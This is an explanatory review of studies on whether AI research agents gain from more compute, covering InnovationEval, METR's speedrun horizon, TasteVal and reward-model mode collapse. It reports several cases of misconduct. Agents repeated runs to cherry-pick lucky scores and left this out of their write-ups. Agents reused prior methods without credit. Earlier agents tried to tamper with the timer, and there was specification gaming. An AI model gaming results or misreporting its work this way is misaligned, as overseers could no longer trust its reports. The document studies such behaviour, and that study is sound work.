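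There is more evidence of a hardware problem for the other two agents. In GPU fields, 33% of Claude Code's papers were underpowered, compared with 13% in other fields. For Kimi Code, the figures were 92% and 67%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the broader scope of GPU research, but a shortage of GPU time would produce the same pattern. They did not rerun either agent on H100s.

Longer working time also went with fewer underpowered experiments. Claude Code averaged 13.0 hours per paper and had the fewest, Codex averaged 6.8 hours and fell in between, and Kimi Code averaged 4.1 hours and had the most. Longer work may produce sounder experiments, but each agent ran on a different model, so differences in model quality might explain both.

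A comparison with a much more expensive system suggests the opposite. Analemma, which builds research agents, reported spending $104,000 on its system FARS, or about $1,040 per paper. The Stanford tool gave FARS papers an average score of 5.06, below the 5.45 for Claude Code's papers, which cost $9 each. Here, too, the two systems differ in almost every way, and the scoring tool barely distinguishes accepted papers from rejected ones.

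ResearchArena is good evidence that three agents performed poorly across many fields. It has only one comparison that tests whether more compute helps, which supports a narrow claim about Codex and faster processors.

### InnovationEval: 3,000 GPU-hours to match a human method

The research organisation Epoch AI gave its agents much more experiment compute. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one people recently published. The agent must not have seen the published technique, but it doesn't have to find the same one.

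The first technique in the test was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for more than two weeks, to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing method. Neither had internet access.

Owen and Bye report the results as a share of the human gain:

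(agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

In a hypothetical example, if the baseline solved 50% of the test problems and SDPO solved 60%, a technique that solved 53.5% would have 35% of the gain. GPT-5.6 Sol reached that 35% share on a generous reading, but its technique made training considerably slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and counted only the improvements that the task allowed, the share fell to 15%. Sol also appears to have copied its technique from earlier methods available to it, so even 15% is weak evidence of invention.

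Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although the agent claimed one. The claimed gain came from repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Training involves chance, so even identical runs end with slightly different scores. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the technique does nothing. Owen and Bye excluded gains of this kind from the results.

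Both agents repeated runs in this way and recognised in their logs that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training). It mentioned them in its write-up only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also described the new techniques in detail in their write-ups, though these techniques had little effect, and gave hardly any credit to the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye call the repeated runs likely reward hacking but leave open how much of this was cheating and how much was confusion.

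More GPU-hours allow an agent to run more repeats, and the best score from more repeats tends to be higher. Its claimed scores could therefore rise with GPU-hours even if its technique contributed nothing.

InnovationEval tests agents on one problem at one budget, so it cannot show whether spending more would improve their results. It does show that agents can fall well short of a human result after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Fable 5's result is weaker evidence of this, because Anthropic limits the model's ability to do AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues found when they tried to use it.

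Owen and Bye also tested whether the agents failed only because they lacked the idea for SDPO. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO, without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 started implementing SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. In a separate run, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the published result.

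Fable 5.1's decision is especially informative because people had already shown that the idea worked. The agent's negative results must therefore have come from a faulty implementation or a poor test. When an agent in a shadow evaluation dropped an idea after a small test, the idea might have been worthless. More compute would help if the tests were too small, but the agent would have to suspect that they were.

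### The expenditure horizon

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, measured how an agent's results changed as its spending grew, which the other two studies did not. It compared the resulting curves with the cost of human labour. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which spending on an agent or on a human yields the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the human is better value above it.

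The measure assumes that agents' returns shrink faster than people's, which METR considers a good description of current agents. An agent that stayed ahead of people at every budget would have no horizon. The measure also requires a task with a score, so it tests optimisation, which is only part of research.

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible. Every run uses eight H100s, but participants may change the training recipe. Between May 2024 and April 2026, participants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

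To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the leading contributors, who recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. After METR corrected these estimates against the interviews, they came to about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. The rate hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so METR treats it as constant and assumes that $5,000 of labour cuts training time by 2% and $10,000 by 4%.

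The agents started from record 78, with a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each of six models had five days, constant access to 32 GPUs, and up to $10,000 to cover tokens and GPU time. When agents declared the job finished too soon, the scaffold prompted them to continue, which addressed the problem of unspent budgets. After agents in earlier versions tried to cheat, METR put the timer and the final check out of their reach.

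As in InnovationEval, lucky scores made the agents look better than they were. When a solution appeared to make progress, METR reran it at least 40 times. All the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, so both have a horizon of $0. The other four models, including GPT-5.2, have horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 has the highest, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300.

Dividing a horizon by the human cost of 1% gives the speed-up the agent had achieved at that point. For Opus 4.8, $3,300 divided by $2,500 is 1.32, so the agent had cut the training time by 1.32%, or about 1.1 seconds, when it had spent $3,300. METR also calculated the horizons with cheaper and more expensive human labour. The same division then gives three points on each agent's spending curve:

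| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speed-up at that point | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speed-up at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

GPT-5.5 achieved a 0.92% speed-up with its first $2,300 and gained only about 0.02 percentage points more with the next $7,100. At METR's main estimate, $7,100 of human labour would have produced a 2.8% speed-up. The horizons are rounded, so the last digit of each speed-up is unreliable, but the curve is clearly almost flat after the first few thousand dollars. The curve for Opus 4.8 flattens similarly. Its last horizon is above the $10,000 budget, so that point probably rests on the assumption that the agent would have made no further progress.

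METR describes the newer models' gains as roughly "log-linear" into the thousands of dollars, so each doubling of spending adds about the same improvement. If going from $1,000 to $2,000 adds a quarter of a percentage point, the next quarter point costs another $2,000 and the one after that another $4,000. The figures in the table suggest that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were gaining even less than this by the end of the runs.

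### Why the agents' curves flatten

METR attributes some of the cost to its own scaffold. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the spending in most runs, and the agents probably ran far more of them than they needed. But a cheaper scaffold would barely change GPT-5.5's horizon, because the agent's speed-up levelled off at about 0.94%. Achieving that speed-up with human labour costs roughly $2,350, regardless of how much the agent spends.

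METR offers an "apple-picking" model to explain the flattening. Even if an agent can beat a human on a budget of $1,000, a second run won't double the gain if the agent can reach only the lower branches. The first run picks most of the apples within reach and leaves few for the second. A person works more slowly at first but can reach higher, so further spending continues to bring results.

Consistent with this, the logs show that GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, most of them new combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would accept changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rest included tricks such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target. The maintainer admired one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way of loading the training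 data, which the agent found by studying the timings in its logs.

The human contributors achieved much more with much less hardware. One of them set 18 records with about $3,000 of GPU time in total, mostly on one GPU at a time. An agent that used its full $10,000 budget would typically have spent $7,000 to $9,000 of it on experiments, for a speed-up of at most about 1.5%. One of the two contributors told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

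People also spend most of their time on ideas that fail. One contributor spent about 25 hours on a record that saved 0.7%, including about 20 hours exploring ideas that mostly failed. The contributor kept looking for different kinds of ideas, whereas the agents switched to adjusting settings early in their runs.

The estimate of $2,500 may well be too low. It leaves out, for example, about 500 hours that one contributor spent over a year thinking about the contest and chatting with others. A higher human cost makes the agents look like better value and raises their horizons, as the table shows, but it doesn't change the shape of their curves. The starting point is a more serious concern. An AI set at least one of the records before number 78, so earlier agents may have found some of the improvements that these agents could have found.

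METR tried an older starting point, record 12, and found that the models had memorized later solutions. In one run, Opus 4.7 set out to apply "known speedrun improvements". METR did not count those runs as evidence, because an agent that recalls the answers gets a high return on very little spending.

Of the three studies, only METR's measures the return to spending over a range of budgets. METR found no return for two older models, and a positive return for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 that had almost vanished by the end. The task had a clear score, so an agent could find out whether any change helped. Open-ended research has no such score, so extra money might achieve even less there. But a new research question may have more easy discoveries left than a contest that people have worked on for two years.

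### The case for compute

Leading laboratories spend far more on agents than any of these trials did. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. In METR's trial, tokens accounted for perhaps $1,000 to $3,000 of the $10,000 cost of a run, about what the median OpenAI researcher uses in a day. The trials don't rule out that agents would start to make progress again at ten or a hundred times the budget.

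OpenAI's researchers, however, direct their agents. The researchers can choose the problem and throw out a bad result before spending much more on it. Their spending suggests that agents are useful to a skilled person, but it doesn't show that an agent working alone could make good use of $23,000 a day. METR calls the combination of a person and agents "hybrid" optimisation and did not test it.

The trials may also have been too short. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) found that agents needed over 11 hours to reach their best performance on a set of AI research tasks, while Codex averaged 6.8 hours per ResearchArena paper. However, the InnovatorBench agents ran older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4. Extra hours are also of little use to an agent that stops early, and those agents' problems included impatience and poor resource management.

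Money can also be spent on more attempts. METR made one long run per model, and Epoch's early results cover a single problem. If an agent has a 5% chance of a real discovery in one attempt, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one discovery in twenty attempts. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but the apple-picking model implies that an agent's attempts tend to fail for the same reason. Someone must also find the good result among the twenty. In the speedrun, timing the entries can do much of this. In open-ended research, a person would have to check twenty papers, some of which might be as misleading as the write-ups in InnovationEval.

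A stronger objection is that the models tested were older ones. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the best performers in METR's trial, also failed to improve the leading solution in a similar contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. According to the title of a post about that contest, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Fable 5 has set a new best result. "Specification gaming" is another name for reward hacking, so the record alone doesn't show how much of the progress was useful. Still, a newer model may find improvements that Opus 4.8 could not.

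Laboratories have since released newer models than any in the three studies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This result again describes how well the models performed and does not show how much they would gain from a larger budget.

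None of the three studies varied training compute, which may be the most important kind. In METR's trial, with a budget of up to $10,000, GPT-5 achieved no speed-up and GPT-5.5 achieved one of about 1%. The value of run-time and experiment compute therefore depends on the model, and something about how GPT-5.5 was made increased that value. OpenAI may have changed the training compute, the data and the rewards between the two versions, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

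A direct test would train several models by the same recipe with different amounts of compute, then measure how each one's performance changes with spending during the task. If more training compute raised the point at which performance levels off, a shortage of training compute would explain the failures, even though spending another $7,000 during the task barely helped GPT-5.5.

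## Twenty models compared on designing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave the same research tasks to 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 to see whether newer ones do better. Outsiders can make this comparison even though they can't train frontier models by one recipe with different amounts of compute. The results are the strongest evidence that newer models are closing the gap with human researchers. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched human experts' scores with less than half as much experiment compute.

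"Taste" here means research judgement, which Jaffe and Sherburn define as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal covers only the last two.

### How TasteVal separates judgement from coding

TasteVal has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning a model and defending a model against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks from scratch and keep them secret so that models can't learn the answers in training, but they published the instructions for one task they left out of TasteVal. The researcher is given about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them for training a small language model. The score is the model's average error in predicting new text, with every language counted equally. Only 12 million of the tokens are in Zulu, so a researcher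 who gives each language an equal share must repeat the Zulu text between four and five times. It may be better to give Zulu a smaller share and repeat it less. The researcher has to decide whether to spend any of the budget on that question and, if so, which experiments would settle it.

The model under test acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. A monitoring model rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions itself. Another rejects reports in which the Coder suggests what to try next. The Researcher sees each entry's validation score, but its final score comes from a separate test set whose results it never sees.

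A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of wall-clock time, whichever comes first. The scaffold prevented almost every model from finishing earlier, so TasteVal could not have detected the habit of stopping early that Opus 4.8 showed in the shadow evaluations.

For comparison, 24 human experts directed the same Coder under the same limits. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant literature first. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This baseline is demanding because it is the best of about three human attempts, while a model's result is an average over six.

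### The compute multiplier

The main measure in TasteVal is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed to reach a score / GPU-hours the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. Two runs rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. If the model ends its 40 hours at a score the expert passed after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25x.

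A multiplier of 2x means reaching the same result in half the time on the same processor. Halving the time is not equivalent to halving the number of processors, because the Researcher runs one experiment at a time and can learn from each before planning the next. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the results with a geometric mean, so 2x on one task and 0.5x on another average to 1x. Direct comparison with the experts doesn't work for models far from their level, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results to the experts' scale.

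The performance multiplier places the final score, without accounting for time, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution earns 0 and the expert's solution earns 1. The table gives both measures for ten of the models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 (0.02–0.23) | 0.29 (0.09–0.59) |
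| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| o3 | 0.08 (0.04–0.16) | 0.43 (0.18–0.61) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |

On the standard scaffold, Opus 5.5 is the only model whose whole interval for the compute multiplier lies above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but excluding that task for every model hardly changes its result (2.25x). Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in the figure for any one model.

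The models were also far cheaper. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, and an expert's run cost $9,123, most of it salary.

### Why one trend accelerates and the other doesn't

Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 that month, it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0. The performance multiplier has doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no such break.

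Both can be true because progress on a task slows as the easy improvements run out. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that scores 0.9 after 40 hours has a performance multiplier of 0.9x, but its compute multiplier is only 20/40, or 0.5x. If its successor scores 1.0 after 40 hours, the performance multiplier rises by 11% and the compute multiplier doubles.

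The table fits this account. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the performance multiplier rose about 2.4-fold and the compute multiplier about fourfold. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose just 13%, but the compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold. Steady progress in final scores could therefore make the compute multiplier accelerate suddenly once models came close to the experts.

That may not be the whole explanation. The performance scores are noisy, and the most likely date for a break in their trend is also December 2025. A break that large would appear by chance about 12% of the time, so Jaffe and Sherburn do not count it. The way models work also seems to have really changed. Claude Fable 5.1 was still improving its test score after 30 hours in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 mostly adjusted the settings of their first working solution.

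The compute multiplier is the right figure for forecasting how fast AI research will go on a fixed stock of chips, but final performance is a better guide to how good the finished work will be. The lead over the experts in final performance is small.

### What TasteVal leaves out

In TasteVal the researcher starts with a well-defined problem and sees a reliable score after each entry. These conditions may help explain why Opus 4.8 matched the experts' final performance there, while the graders rejected both of its papers in the shadow evaluations.

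Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of the difference with "messy" versions of four tasks. The Researcher knew that a score existed but could not see it, the validation set or the scoring method. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14x to 0.06x for the older Opus 4.5. At the recent rate of one doubling every three months, the drop for Opus 5.0 equals about three months of progress. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with visible scores, so the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage.

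Both models responded sensibly, building their own evaluation sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled the hidden one. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. So current models can work without being given a score, and the newer one was better at finding a substitute. But the messy tasks still had a fixed goal, so the Researcher never had to ask whether the problem was worth solving, and Jaffe and Sherburn took care to describe that goal clearly enough that luck would not decide the outcome.

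Choosing problems is hard to test in the same way, because there is no later result to compare the choice with. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, a model chooses between two proposals for AI safety research. The benchmark has 92 pairs and treats the preferences of experienced safety researchers as the right answers. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with those answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that scored 77% would predict these researchers' preferences as well as a colleague could, but this wouldn't show that it could tell which project would have worked.

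Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, to see how often better research judgement alone would make progress keep accelerating. The share of simulations with this outcome rose from 51% to 88%. The calculation assumes that models get better at choosing problems as quickly as at designing experiments, but TasteVal has no data on that. They call the exercise a naive extrapolation.

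Even within TasteVal, the experts handled evidence more carefully. The strongest of them measured how much the score varied between identical runs and ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also packed several training runs into one experiment and seldom gave up on an idea partway through, cancelling 0.6 experiments per run compared with the experts' 5.4. These habits resemble the failures in open-ended trials, but they did little harm in TasteVal because its designers chose tasks with low-noise scoring. In a study with noisy data and no test set, the same habits could lead to a false conclusion.

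TasteVal also required very little invention. A model with web access sorted 540 of the models' entries by originality. Some followed an existing recipe, some combined known components and a few changed the structure of a component. None contained a structural component new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The experts' entries didn't contain one either. Of those, 72% combined known components, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% modified a component.

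### Why the trend can't separate scale from training

The trend doesn't show whether scale is solving the problem, because training compute and training methods both change with each generation, as they may have between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 in the speedrun. Suppose each new model has three times the training compute of the last and also spends more of its training on long tasks with tools. If the multiplier doubles every generation, either the extra compute or the extra training on long tasks could explain all of the improvement. Data on more generations would not separate the two explanations as long as compute and methods keep changing together.

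Recent models have improved at TasteVal faster than their general ability would suggest. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the compute multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 index points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points afterwards. Training models on research would produce this pattern, but the flattening of the experts' curves could also produce it, and Jaffe and Sherburn think the laboratories may not be training directly for research judgement yet.

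The older models allow a rough comparison. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*, GPT-4o was the basis for o1 and o3, OpenAI's early reasoning models. The three should therefore share much of their pretraining and differ mainly in post-training and in how long they think. Their compute multipliers are 0.06x, 0.07x and 0.08x, so the new post-training made almost no visible difference. But the intervals are too wide to rule out a large effect, and GPT-4o ran on a simpler scaffold.

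One TasteVal experiment held training fixed and varied how much Opus 5.0 thought. At low, medium and maximum effort, its compute multiplier was 0.58x, 0.97x and 1.29x. A modified scaffold that made the model keep thinking while experiments ran raised this to 2.11x. In those runs the model commonly made numerical predictions and wrote down in advance what would make it stop an experiment. On the six tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn used for a direct comparison, the modified scaffold was 1.38 times as efficient as maximum effort alone, with an interval of 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain from the scaffold may be partly luck. More run-time compute seems to improve experiment design, at least when there is a score. The speedrun agents, by contrast, gained almost nothing from the last few thousand dollars, most of which was spent on experiments.

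### OpenAI's figures from its own laboratory

TasteVal's tasks are artificial, so measurements from a working laboratory are a useful check. OpenAI estimates how often its researchers' coding agents complete assigned tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

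The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These figures don't fit a simple split between easy engineering and hard judgement. Engineering inside a large company's own systems may be much harder than the engineering in the independent trials.

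OpenAI's researchers still do most of the work that the independent trials found agents bad at. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that high-level planning remained a rare use of agents in the company's September figures. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's specialists credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining specialists had developed ideas jointly with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Staff generally thought they were better than the models at choosing promising directions, though one doubted that this would last. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved.

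A change in the mix of tasks can raise the average success rate by itself. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving-code tasks. If monitoring makes up a tenth of the tasks and serving code the rest, the overall rate is about 30%. If monitoring grows to four tenths, the overall rate rises to about 47%, although the agents have not improved at either kind of task. Grouping the tasks by length does not prevent this, since tasks of the same length can be of different kinds. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, in which case the published rates would understate the improvement.

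The median researcher's daily use of agents also rose, from a little over $600 worth in mid-August to four times that in October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Some of the higher success rate might come from agents thinking longer or making more attempts. As in TasteVal, too many things changed at once to tell which helped.

### Whether scale alone would be enough

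According to The Decoder, a growing number of AI researchers consider the large labs' language-model approach a dead end. Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known critics, make different arguments against it.

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed why models do very well on difficult evaluations but make elementary mistakes in ordinary use. One explanation he offered is that developers design reinforcement learning tasks with the evaluations in mind, because they want good results at launch. If models also generalise poorly from what they practise, they will be better at the evaluations than at ordinary work. He compared such a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and knows every technique, and said that a student who did well after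 100 hours would probably have the better career. Sutskever doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, and thought the field had to go back to looking for new ideas.

Applied to research agents, this argument concerns training targets. It would explain why a model designs good experiments when it can see a score but picks poor data when it can't. TasteVal gives the argument mixed support. Its tasks were new and secret, so no model could have practised them. Newer models still did better, so some generalisation must be taking place. But improving a score over many experiments is a familiar kind of task, and doing well on a new example of it shows less than doing well at research without a score.

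LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to the language model itself. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) argues that an intelligent agent needs a model of the world so that it can predict the consequences of its actions and plan by comparing those predictions. The paper proposes a system that learns to predict abstract descriptions of what will happen next. LeCun does not expect larger language models to acquire this ability by predicting text. If he is right, better rewards will not fix research agents that are language models.

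Part of TasteVal has some bearing on this, because designing an experiment well involves predicting its result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked several models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. They measured each error relative to the typical change from one experiment to the next. Guessing no change in score gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation alone accounts for at least 0.21. The best models had closed about half of the gap between these two figures, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030. Language models can therefore predict the outcome of some actions, and they are slowly improving. But LeCun is mainly concerned with the physical world, and predicting a benchmark score is a much narrower problem.

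Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that AI research may not need much of what the critics say is missing. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) concludes that the field is mostly more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, make some part of it larger, see what breaks and fix it. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, are rare. Clark doubts that AI can yet produce such ideas, but he expects even fairly uncreative systems could improve their successors, though more slowly. In May 2026 he estimated at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

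TasteVal supports Clark on one point, since both the experts and the best models got their results by combining known methods. His other evidence comes largely from tasks with a score. In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, models have to make a small training program run faster, and the average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. The agents in the shadow evaluations needed to do more than improve a score, but they didn't need an insight as big as the transformer. They failed at routine parts of research, such as choosing data that made a test fair and going back to an idea they had dropped too soon. If Lego-style research also depends on this kind of judgement, Clark has to show more than that great insights are rare.

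Clark would change his mind if AI research were not fully automated by the end of 2028. He writes that this would reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current paradigm that human invention would have to fix. It would still be unclear what scale can do, because larger models trained by the current recipe might keep failing while a different recipe succeeded but needed even more compute. Sutskever's position allows for this, since he expects researchers to keep using very large computers.

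The two cases are easy to confuse. Suppose a model trained by the current recipe scores 20 on some test of open-ended research, and 27 with a hundred times the compute. A model trained by a new recipe scores 10 at the smaller scale and 45 at the larger one. A lab that only scaled up the current recipe would conclude that compute had stopped helping, and one that tried the new recipe only at the smaller scale would abandon it. A lab that changed both at once would see its score rise from 20 to 45. It could not attribute the gain to the recipe alone, which lowers the score at the smaller scale, or to compute alone, which adds only 7 points under the current recipe.

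## How reward models trained on human preferences narrow the range of ideas

Some developers of open models release a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, which allows a cleaner comparison. All the copies share the same pretraining, so a shortage of pretraining compute can't explain differences between them. One such difference is mode collapse, in which training narrows a model's outputs to a few typical answers. A research agent with mode collapse might keep proposing the same few hypotheses when repeatedly asked for new ones.

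Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that mode collapse stems from raters' preference for familiar text, which they call typicality bias. Earlier explanations mostly blamed inadequate reward models or the training algorithm. If Zhang and colleagues are right, even a reward model that predicted its raters' preferences perfectly would narrow the range of answers, because it would reproduce their bias.

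### Measuring the preference for familiar text

Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easy-to-read text to be truer. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same tendency in HelpSteer, a training dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more familiar answer in each pair was rated more helpful.

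Their measure of familiarity was the probability that a pretrained model assigns to the answer, which is high for text that resembles much of what people write. They described the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

Here y is an answer, r_true(y) is its real usefulness, and π_ref(y) is its probability under the pretrained model. α measures how much raters reward familiarity for its own sake, and would be zero if they did not. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one pretrained model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

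An α of 0.57 indicates a mild preference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters will prefer one answer to another about 60% of the time if its tokens are, on average, twice as probable.

Some of this preference may not be bias. When two answers are equally correct, the clearer or better organised one may be both more probable and more helpful. The estimate would count a preference for that clarity as a preference for familiar answers.

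### How a mild preference can narrow a model

With β again setting the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the exact solution of the RLHF objective is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so one divides by the total to get probabilities. Now substitute the reward with typicality bias. The exponential of a sum is a product, and exp((α/β) · log π_ref(y)) is the same as π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. The two powers of π_ref combine:

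π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

If several ideas are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving the starting probability raised to a power greater than one. This shifts probability from rare ideas to common ones.

Suppose a model initially proposes three equally good ideas with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If α/β = 1, the power is 2, and the squared probabilities are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the second row of the table.

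| α/β | Idea A | Idea B | Idea C | Chance that C appears in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bias) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.0007 | 1.4% |

Because of the bias, idea C has to be better than A to keep its original odds against A. Unbiased training would preserve the odds between equally good ideas. The required advantage in true reward is α times the natural logarithm of 6 (the ratio of their starting probabilities), or about 1.8α. In research, raters would have to see that advantage before anyone had run the experiment.

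The derivation gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The estimate of 0.57 for α is based on the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, the equivalent α in the formula is only 0.0057, so α/β would reach 1 only if β were about 0.006. Training also stops short of the exact solution that the derivation assumes. Measurements on trained models are therefore a better guide to how much diversity is lost.

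### Where open models lose their diversity

Zhang and colleagues measured diversity in the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model family built on Llama 3.1. They used each saved checkpoint of the model to continue poems, converted the outputs into vectors that represent their meaning, and calculated the average similarity between pairs. The diversity score is one minus that average, expressed as a percentage.

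The pretrained model scored 45.4%. Its score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and then to 10.8% after training on preferences. For the preference stage, Tulu's developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of answers without fitting a separate reward model. DPO is designed to reach the same exact solution as RLHF, so the derivation also applies to it.

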